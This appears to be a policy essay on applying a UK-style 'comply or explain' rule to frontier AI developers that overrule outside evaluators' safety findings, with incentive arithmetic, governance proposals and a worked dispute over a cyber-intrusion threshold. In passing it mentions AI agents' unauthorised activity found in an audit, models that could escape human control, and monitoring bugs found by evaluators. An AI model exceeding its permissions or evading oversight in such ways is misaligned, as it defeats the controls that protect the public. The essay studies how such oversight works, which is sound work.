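The UK Code relies on shareholders, who lose money if a board performs badly. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq. A delayed model could cost them money, so they could have more reason to complain if the company followed its evaluator's findings than if it departed from them. Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said that concern for the share price may cloud decisions about delaying risky models.

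British governments have tried using the Code to protect people other than shareholders. In 2016 Theresa May promised to put employees on company boards. Her government decided not to legislate and instead asked the FRC for a comply-or-explain provision. The provision offered companies three ways of consulting their staff, only one of which put a worker on the board. Cheffins and Reddy complain that the Code lets policymakers avoid difficult choices while appearing to act. A government under pressure to regulate AI could use an explanation rule the same way.

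The largest investors arguably do bear much of the loss. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the big pension and sovereign wealth funds own shares in nearly every large company. If one developer's model made serious cyberattacks easier, these funds would lose money on the banks and retailers that criminals attacked. This gives them a financial reason to object to a reckless release, but it isn't clear that they would act on it. Cheffins and Reddy doubt that investors will press companies to protect others when it means giving up profits, and they note that even the head of the asset manager BlackRock has linked its interest in sustainability to investors' returns.

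Employees may be a more useful audience. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. A developer can't easily replace its best researchers, so it has to care whether they find its reasons convincing. But employees also gain from releases. NPR reports that Anthropic's employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in shares.

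Anthropic also has a body that could read an explanation on the public's behalf. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with its social mission. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. A threshold finding would cause the kind of dispute in which Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR this could happen, one over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests.

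### Time to correct a mistake

Shareholders who realise they have kept the wrong chair can vote for a new one the following year. They will have lost some money, but the company will usually survive. Some decisions about AI models can't be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies other people have made. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that for irreversible decisions, control is meaningful only if somebody can intervene beforehand.

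People may also take a long time to recognise a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity by its agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Investors or journalists with only a published explanation would be unlikely to recognise a problem sooner than engineers with full access to the company's systems.

A release is easier to reverse when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can restrict access, add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer can also publish its reasons before going ahead, as Marks & Spencer did when it extended its chairman's term. These measures would work reasonably well for a model that occasionally helps with minor fraud, because the damage builds up gradually and the developer can respond, but much less well for a model that can help design a biological weapon, because withdrawing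 it doesn't take back the instructions it has already given.

### Facts that outsiders can check

Anyone can work out how long a chair has been on the board, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is above a cyberattack threshold or whether the evaluator's test was fair. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of audit that could rule out serious deception by the company, though they don't think it is feasible yet.

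The public may not need to check the facts behind a developer's explanation, because the evaluator has already seen much of the evidence and could say whether the explanation is accurate. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo, to assess its work from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes some of Apollo's terms. Under those terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

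Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms would let an evaluator warn the public that an explanation relies on evidence nobody else can see. Shareholders usually get less help than that when they read about a chair's independence.

### Reasons that a developer can publish

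A retailer can explain why it wants to keep its chairman without revealing much, but a developer explaining why it departed from a threshold finding may have to describe how it trained its model, or which steps of an attack the model can and can't perform. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

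The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, although it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Even an honest developer might have to leave its best evidence out of its explanation. It could end up publishing a vague paragraph about confidence in its safeguards, which readers could not distinguish from one by a developer that had no better evidence.

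As a partial solution, Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company keep the contents of a decision record secret, but never its existence, and would require the company to state a reason and period for anything withheld. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would at least learn that the developer had overruled its evaluator, but the supervisor would have to judge the reasons, which makes this more like the EU's confidential reports to the AI Office than the UK Code.

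### Companies whose circumstances differ

The Cadbury committee wanted flexibility because companies differ. That reason is weaker for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and they make fairly similar products. Each also set the thresholds in its own safety framework, so it has little basis for arguing that they don't suit it.

Developers differ, however, in how they release their models. One may offer a model to anyone with a credit card, while another restricts it to security companies and monitors what they do with it. The same capability is more dangerous in the first case. A developer could reasonably say that an evaluator had tested its model without safeguards and that the public would never use it without them. That is a good reason to allow different safeguards, but not to let the developer depart from a finding about what the model can do, which it would need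 better evidence to dispute.

### An illustrative example of the developer's incentives

A simple calculation shows why a developer might go ahead when it shouldn't. Suppose it thinks only about its own gains and losses. It departs from the finding when

B > s × pH + q × L

where:

- B is its gain from proceeding
- pH is the expected harm to everyone, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size
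- s is the share of that harm the developer bears itself
- q is the chance that somebody penalises it for a weak explanation
- L is the size of the penalty

In a hypothetical case, a developer gains $500 million by proceeding, and the expected harm is $2 billion. The developer bears 5% of that harm, or $100 million, and faces a 20% chance of a $1 billion penalty, which adds $200 million to its expected cost. That cost comes to $300 million, so the developer proceeds and expects to be $200 million better off, even though the expected harm is four times its gain. Customers might also benefit from the model, but they would have to gain more than $1.5 billion to make the decision worthwhile overall.

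The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the developer stopped.

| | Original value | The developer stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from proceeding (B) | $500 million | $300 million or less |
| Expected harm (pH) | $2 billion | $6 billion or more |
| Share of the harm it bears (s) | 5% | 15% or more |
| Chance of a penalty (q) | 20% | 40% or more |
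| Size of the penalty (L) | $1 billion | $2 billion or more |

The expected harm would have to triple, to 12 times the developer's gain, to change the decision by itself. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of receiving it would also change the decision.

The EU's AI Act generally caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover, so a developer would need a turnover of about $33 billion to face a $1 billion fine. Such a fine would be for breaking the Act rather than for explaining a decision badly. METR notes that the commitments in a developer's published framework are legally binding in California, but this would require a developer to explain its departures only if it had promised to.

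The 5% share depends heavily on what the company is worth. Suppose the $2 billion represents a 0.1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster. If the disaster wiped out a company worth $100 billion, its shareholders would lose 5% of the total, the most they could lose. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times. The same 0.1% chance of losing everything would cost its shareholders an expected $1.75 billion, enough to reverse the result. The most valuable developers may therefore have more reason to be careful than the example suggests, provided their executives believe the estimate.

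But they also gain more by proceeding. WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the next 12 months. At that rate, $500 million lasts less than three days. A delay wouldn't waste all of the spending, because the company could use the computers for something else, but holding back a flagship model for a month could easily cost more than the example assumes.

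Penalising only weak explanations also lets a developer reduce its chance of a penalty by writing a better explanation, without making its model any safer. If the explanation is good enough to reduce that chance to zero, the developer's expected cost in this calculation drops to $100 million and it has even more reason to proceed.

This matters less if it is hard to write a good explanation for a bad decision. Suppose a second developer also gains $500 million but expects its model to cause only $100 million of harm. If readers can tell the difference, the second developer might face a 5% chance of a penalty and the original developer a 50% chance. The second then has an expected cost of $55 million and rightly proceeds, while the original has an expected cost of $600 million and rightly stops.

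If readers instead punish each departure with a probability of 50%, the second developer's expected cost rises to $505 million, so it stops too, even though its gain is five times the expected harm. If the probability is only 20%, both developers proceed. A penalty works well only if someone can tell good reasons from bad ones, which investors in British companies have rarely tried to do.

### Rivalry between developers

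Competition gives a developer two more reasons to proceed. A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival, so it gains more by proceeding. It may also decide that most of the harm will happen anyway once the rival releases a similar model. Suppose its gain rises to $800 million and it attributes only $400 million of the expected harm to itself. Its expected cost falls to $220 million, and the penalty would have to reach $3.9 billion to deter it. If its rivals reason the same way, they all release their models, and each can claim that its own release made little difference.

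A rule that bound every developer would reduce this problem, because a company that stopped would know its rivals had to stop too. Anthropic's proposal, under which the government could block a model that fails its tests, has this advantage. Under comply or explain, any developer can depart from a finding, so one that complies can't rely on the others to do the same.

Comply or explain is easier to start than a binding limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that one developer can publish how it makes decisions without waiting for the others, because doing so needn't slow it down or reveal how its models work. If it alone accepted a binding limit, it could fall behind without making the world any safer. Developers are therefore more likely to accept comply or explain voluntarily, but it also does less to address competition.

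Some developers say they will slow down anyway. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Investors bought the shares knowing this. But Anthropic has yet to face a clear threshold finding against a valuable model, and the promise will mean much more if the company keeps it when that happens.

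One published departure would probably make the next easier, especially if nothing bad happened to the first company. The commercial benefit would be obvious, even if the harm had not appeared yet. In the original example, a developer that saw a rival escape criticism might halve its estimate of the chance of a penalty, cutting its expected cost from $300 million to $200 million.

The developers' own policies could make this worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have released. When one company releases a riskier model, another may be able to do the same without departing from its framework, and would then have nothing to explain.

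But publication can also discourage departures. The same paper suggests that publishing the results of reviews could reduce the pressure to release untested models, because companies could see that their competitors were taking precautions. A developer that knows its rivals have complied has less reason to assume they are skipping precautions, and it would attract more attention if it were the only one to depart.

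British experience suggests that a code's first few years matter a good deal. Cheffins and Reddy think that if companies had ignored the Cadbury Code, investors would quickly have lost interest in departures and the rule would have lost its force. The Cadbury committee pressed companies hard to comply, and most of the larger ones did. But there were nearly 2,000 listed companies, so a few stubborn boards made little difference. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a single departure could change what the whole industry regards as normal.

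### Findings that suit an explanation rule

Whether a finding suits comply-or-explain depends mainly on what happens if the developer is wrong to depart from it, but also on what the evaluator examined. A confirmatory assessment, in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, may show only that the developer's tests don't support the conclusion the developer drew from them. The developer can then repeat the tests or defend its method, and the evaluator can check the answer. A finding that the model itself is dangerous leaves less room for an explanation.

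| Finding | Suitable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's tests don't support its safety claim | Yes, if the possible harm is limited | It can repeat the tests or defend its method |
| A required safeguard is missing, but the developer uses another | Yes, if the evaluator can test the alternative | Different safeguards may suit different users |
| A model has reached an early-warning threshold | Usually | The immediate risk is often low and the evidence ambiguous |
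| A model on the developer's own servers could cause limited harm | Usually | The developer can restrict or withdraw it |
| A model could help kill large numbers of people or escape human control | No | A later correction may come too late |
| A model is over a serious threshold and the developer plans to publish its weights | No | Nobody can recall the copies |
| The developer accepts a serious finding but wants to keep up with a rival | No | Its reason does nothing to reduce the harm |

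An evaluator could also be wrong about the findings in the last three rows, and the developer should be able to challenge them. But it can do so while the release is on hold. If the developer turns out to be right, it will have lost some time and money, and perhaps some customers. The company can recover from those losses, whereas the people harmed by a mistaken release might not recover.

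## What would a workable rule require?

A workable rule would require a developer to publish its reasons before it acts against a threshold finding, and let the evaluator respond in public. For more serious findings, someone outside the company would also need the power to hold the model back while the two sides argue. Researchers and developers have proposed many of these terms, usually as part of larger plans for outside scrutiny of AI companies.

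### Proposals that already ask for reasons

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a system very close to comply or explain. Evaluators would work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer would then publish its own report stating which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it is declining any others. Similarly, the developer should give evaluators any extra information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

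The paper doesn't tie the developer's report to the time of its decision, so a developer could go ahead in April and explain why in July. It also focuses on the risks of AI that developers use internally, so many of the resulting recommendations would probably be fixes to monitoring and security. A developer has less reason to refuse those than advice to hold back a product.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of each important decision before the company acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. They say the body that would judge companies' answers would resemble Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that gives its opinion on a bill before parliament votes. The council can't stop the bill, but its opinion is public, so people can see when a government ignores it. This is arguably a better precedent than the UK Code,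 because the judges have examined the particular bill. But some AI decisions can't be undone, whereas parliament can repeal a bad law. Rosenbacke and colleagues say such examples are only illustrations, and disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way.

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals to governments, would require an evaluator to publish a review of each developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would have to state whether it disagrees with the report's main claims and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The framework does not require the developer to respond to the review.

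*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that a company decide, before a review, which actions it would delay if it failed the review. It also warns that a company in a hurry to proceed may fix the problem badly. A rule that covers only departures would miss a bad fix, so the evaluator should also check a company's claim to have complied.

The table gives the source of each possible term. "Inference" marks a term, or part of one, that goes beyond these proposals and draws on experience with company codes and earlier AI evaluations.

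| Term | Origin |
|---|---|
| Publication before the developer acts | Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record beforehand; publishing the reasons at that point is an inference |
| Waiting period | Inference |
| Named decision-maker | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Required contents | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for reasons and a timetable; the rest is mostly inference |
| Evaluator's published reply | Inference, extending Anthropic's published reviews |
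| Independent check of the facts | Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration; a second evaluator is an inference |
| Confidential annex | Rosenbacke and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues |
| Expiry date | Brundage and colleagues for audit findings; applying it to explanations is an inference |
| Escalation | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with time limits from Rosenbacke and colleagues |

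### Before the developer acts

Publishing the notice before the developer acts would avoid the long delays that British annual reports allow, and give people a chance to object while the decision can still change. But competitors would learn from the notice what the developer is about to do. If the developer plans to use the model only internally, the notice may reveal that the model exists.

The rule also needs a waiting period, because a notice published an hour before release would achieve very little. Two weeks seems a reasonable starting point for a model that the developer can later withdraw. A much shorter period could be too short for outside reviews, which often overrun. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident but needed six.

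The waiting period delays a developer even when the developer is right. The evaluator could agree to end the period early once the developer's reasons satisfy it. The rule would also need an exception for urgent repairs, because a developer shouldn't have to wait two weeks to replace a model that is already causing harm.

Naming the person who decided makes it harder for a company to spread responsibility across a committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the name of anyone who overrides a warning, but keep the names of internal critics out of the public summary so that junior staff can object safely. They accept that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon protects a low death rate by refusing very sick patients. To counter this, they would have any later review judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether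 the person disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing.

### The explanation and the evaluator's reply

The FRC's five criteria are a good start, but they were written for boards whose departures are rarely in doubt. An explanation for departing from a threshold finding should also state:

- what the evaluator found, in terms that the evaluator accepts
- whether the developer disputes the facts, the threshold or the safeguard it calls for
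- the evidence for its view, including any that points the other way
- how much risk remains
- what result would change its mind

The last item follows a suggestion by Rosenbacke and colleagues that anyone who claims a system is safe should say what would show it to be unsafe. It is the hardest item to satisfy with boilerplate, though a developer could still write something empty under every heading.

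Brundage and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors and respond to an auditor's preliminary conclusions. Where appropriate, the final record would include the developer's objections and how the auditors dealt with them. This protects the developer before the finding is final. Once the developer has published its explanation, the evaluator needs a similar right to point out anything misleading in it. However, an evaluator may use that right to defend its own mistake, leaving the public with two sets of experts who disagree.

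A developer's right to reply to a finding serves no purpose if the developer can suppress the finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, so the public would learn only the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they could use it whenever they most needed to explain themselves. The paper concludes that developers should not be able to block findings.

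When the two sides disagree about a fact, a second evaluator could check that fact alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for others to reproduce, which would make the second check much quicker. They also suggest arbitration for disputes that the normal process can't settle, as long as it doesn't significantly delay the audit. Qualified evaluators are scarce, though, and a developer may look for a friendly one. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

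Evidence that is too sensitive to publish would go in a confidential annex. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. A developer's explanation for departing from a finding could be handled the same way. The developer might move everything interesting into the annex. The evaluator's confirmation that the public summary is fair would reduce this risk, but outsiders would have to trust it. Each additional reader of the annex would also make a leak more likely.

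### Expiry and escalation

Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit finding and withdraw the finding automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold. Explanations should expire too, for example after 90 days, or sooner if the developer removes a safeguard or opens the model to many more users. Otherwise a reason that was good for a small trial could justify a worldwide release. Renewals take work, and a developer might republish the same text, like the British company that postponed its outside board review year after year. The rule could require new evidence for each renewal.

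Escalation is meant for cases where the person who receives a finding ignores it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes sending findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then sending serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It proposes waiting to add escalation to government, for particularly serious cases, because developers might refuse to host evaluators who could report them.

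METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic seems to have had no formal process of this kind. Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within 24 hours of METR identifying it, so the lack of a process did no obvious harm. But METR's report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

The GovAI-led paper leaves open how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. Any departure from a threshold finding could go to the board automatically, so the evaluator wouldn't have to argue that the concern is serious enough. This wouldn't guarantee a better decision, since board members may want the release as much as the executives do.

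### Three versions of the rule

These terms could form a rule that relies on explanation alone, or one that gives an outsider some power to stop the developer.

| Version | Who can stop the developer? | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | Nobody outside the company | A promise, a contract or a law | The developer can publish good reasons for a bad decision |
| Explanation with a temporary outside veto | An outside body, for a limited time | A contract or a law | The hold may end before anyone has settled the dispute |
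| Explanation for lesser findings, binding rulings for the gravest | An outside body, until it is satisfied or loses an appeal | A law, in practice | A mistaken finding can block a safe model |

A single developer could immediately adopt a rule that only requires it to explain departures from external safety findings. But the rule would then depend on readers to punish weak explanations, which shareholders in British companies have seldom done.

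A temporary veto gives someone time to examine the explanation properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put an independently funded team inside each developer, with authority to stop a short, published list of actions. These include releasing a model above a stated level of capability and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. They also want a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a right to a fast appeal. Since a contract binds only those who sign it, the stops on training and release would take effect once an agreed number of developers had joined.

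One of several options Anthropic offers governments works similarly. The responsible agency would normally have to sue to stop a developer. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what happens when a temporary hold runs out. If the hold lapses automatically, a developer can win by waiting for a slow court, but if it continues until someone lifts it, it could last indefinitely. A sensible compromise would let the outside body extend the hold once, but only if it publishes its reasons and says what test remains to be done.

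The US government has already held models back informally. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. In August, ARI (2026) described the administration as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer can't sensibly answer a finding that nobody has stated, so an outside body should have to publish its grounds for any hold. Anthropic suggests a safeguard that would require the agency to have a specific ground for acting, such as an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, rather than only its own opinion of the risk. Anthropic would benefit from this limit, but the limit would also protect developers from political favouritism.

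Under the third version, a developer could depart from a lesser finding by explaining why, but would have to withhold the model while it challenged a grave one. One of the four schemes in *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, is similar. Developers would have a legal duty to test their models and to pause if they found dangerous capabilities, and they could resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. In another scheme, developers would agree to pause if any of their models failed a single shared auditor's tests, which would address rivalry between them better than separate promises would.

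The third version would also lead to disputes over which findings count as grave. Developers would want the less serious label, and an evaluator might choose it to avoid a conflict. Somebody therefore has to define "grave" before any particular model is evaluated. This is difficult, and proposals tend to postpone it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation said much more about overriding state laws than about how to define thresholds or who would assess them.

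Still, the third version seems best of the three for dangerous models, because it keeps the flexibility of comply-or-explain for decisions a developer can reverse. The other two are useful while there is no such law.

### A disputed finding in March 2027

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to block all requests for help with break-ins before releasing a model if more than 20% of beginners can use the model to break into a test network resembling a small company's. The developer would rather not block these requests, because security staff make them for good reasons. An explanation rule might suit a finding that the model exceeds the 20% limit, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and could withdraw it.

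The evaluator gives the model to 40 beginners, and 12 of them (30%) break into the test network. The developer then finds that the evaluator had left a password in a file on the network, and that six of the 12 used it. Counting those six as failures would lower the rate to 15%, but some of them might have found another way in, so the true rate is unclear.

Under a rule with a two-week waiting period, the dispute might run as follows.

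| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The evaluator sends its finding to the developer |
| 8 March | The developer reports the password; the evaluator admits the mistake but stands by its finding |
| 10 March | The evaluator publishes its finding and the developer publishes its explanation |
| 17 March | The evaluator publishes its reply |
| 22 March | A second evaluator reports on a repeat of the test |
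| 24 March | The developer may release the model |
| 22 June | The explanation expires, 90 days after release |

A boilerplate explanation on 10 March might read:

> We take the evaluator's findings very seriously. Following a thorough review, we have identified limitations in its methodology and remain confident that our safeguards are appropriate.

The developer has a real objection, but readers wouldn't know it from the statement, which doesn't mention the password, the remaining risk or the person who decided. The outside body that receives the confidential annex could reject the statement as incomplete without judging whether the developer is right. The two-week period would then not begin, and the case would go to the developer's board. If the board published a full explanation on 24 March, the earliest release date would move to 7 April. Releasing the model before then would break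 the rule.

This gives the developer a direct reason to write a proper explanation the first time. An adequate one might read:

> The evaluator found that 12 of 40 beginners broke into its test network, above our 20% limit. We dispute the result because six of them used a password the evaluator had left there by mistake. Some of the six might have succeeded anyway, so we don't claim that the true rate is 15%. A second evaluator will repeat the test by 22 March, and we will not proceed if more than eight of 40 people succeed. We will first offer the model, without the block, to 200 business customers and monitor how they use it. One of their employees could still misuse it before we notice. Our chief safety officer, [name], made this decision, which expires on 22 June.

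In its 17 March reply, the evaluator agrees that this account is accurate but says 40 people are too few. The second evaluator finds that seven of 40 beginners (17.5%) succeed on the corrected network. The developer has met its own condition, so it releases the model to the 200 customers on 24 March.

The evaluator has a point, though, because with seven successes out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. Even if 400 people had taken the test with the same success rate, the range would be about 14% to 22%, which still includes the threshold. The developer could have avoided much of this argument by stating in its framework how sure it must be that a model is below the threshold. In June it will need either a better test or a good reason to continue without one.

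The three versions would lead to different results if ten people had succeeded in the second test and the developer had wanted to go ahead anyway. Under explanation alone, the developer could publish a new explanation, wait two more weeks and release the model. Under a temporary veto, the outside body could hold the model for another month while someone ran a larger test. The third version would work like explanation alone in this case, because the possible harm is limited. If the dispute were about biological weapons, however, the third version would keep the model on hold until the developer won its appeal or put the required safeguards in place.
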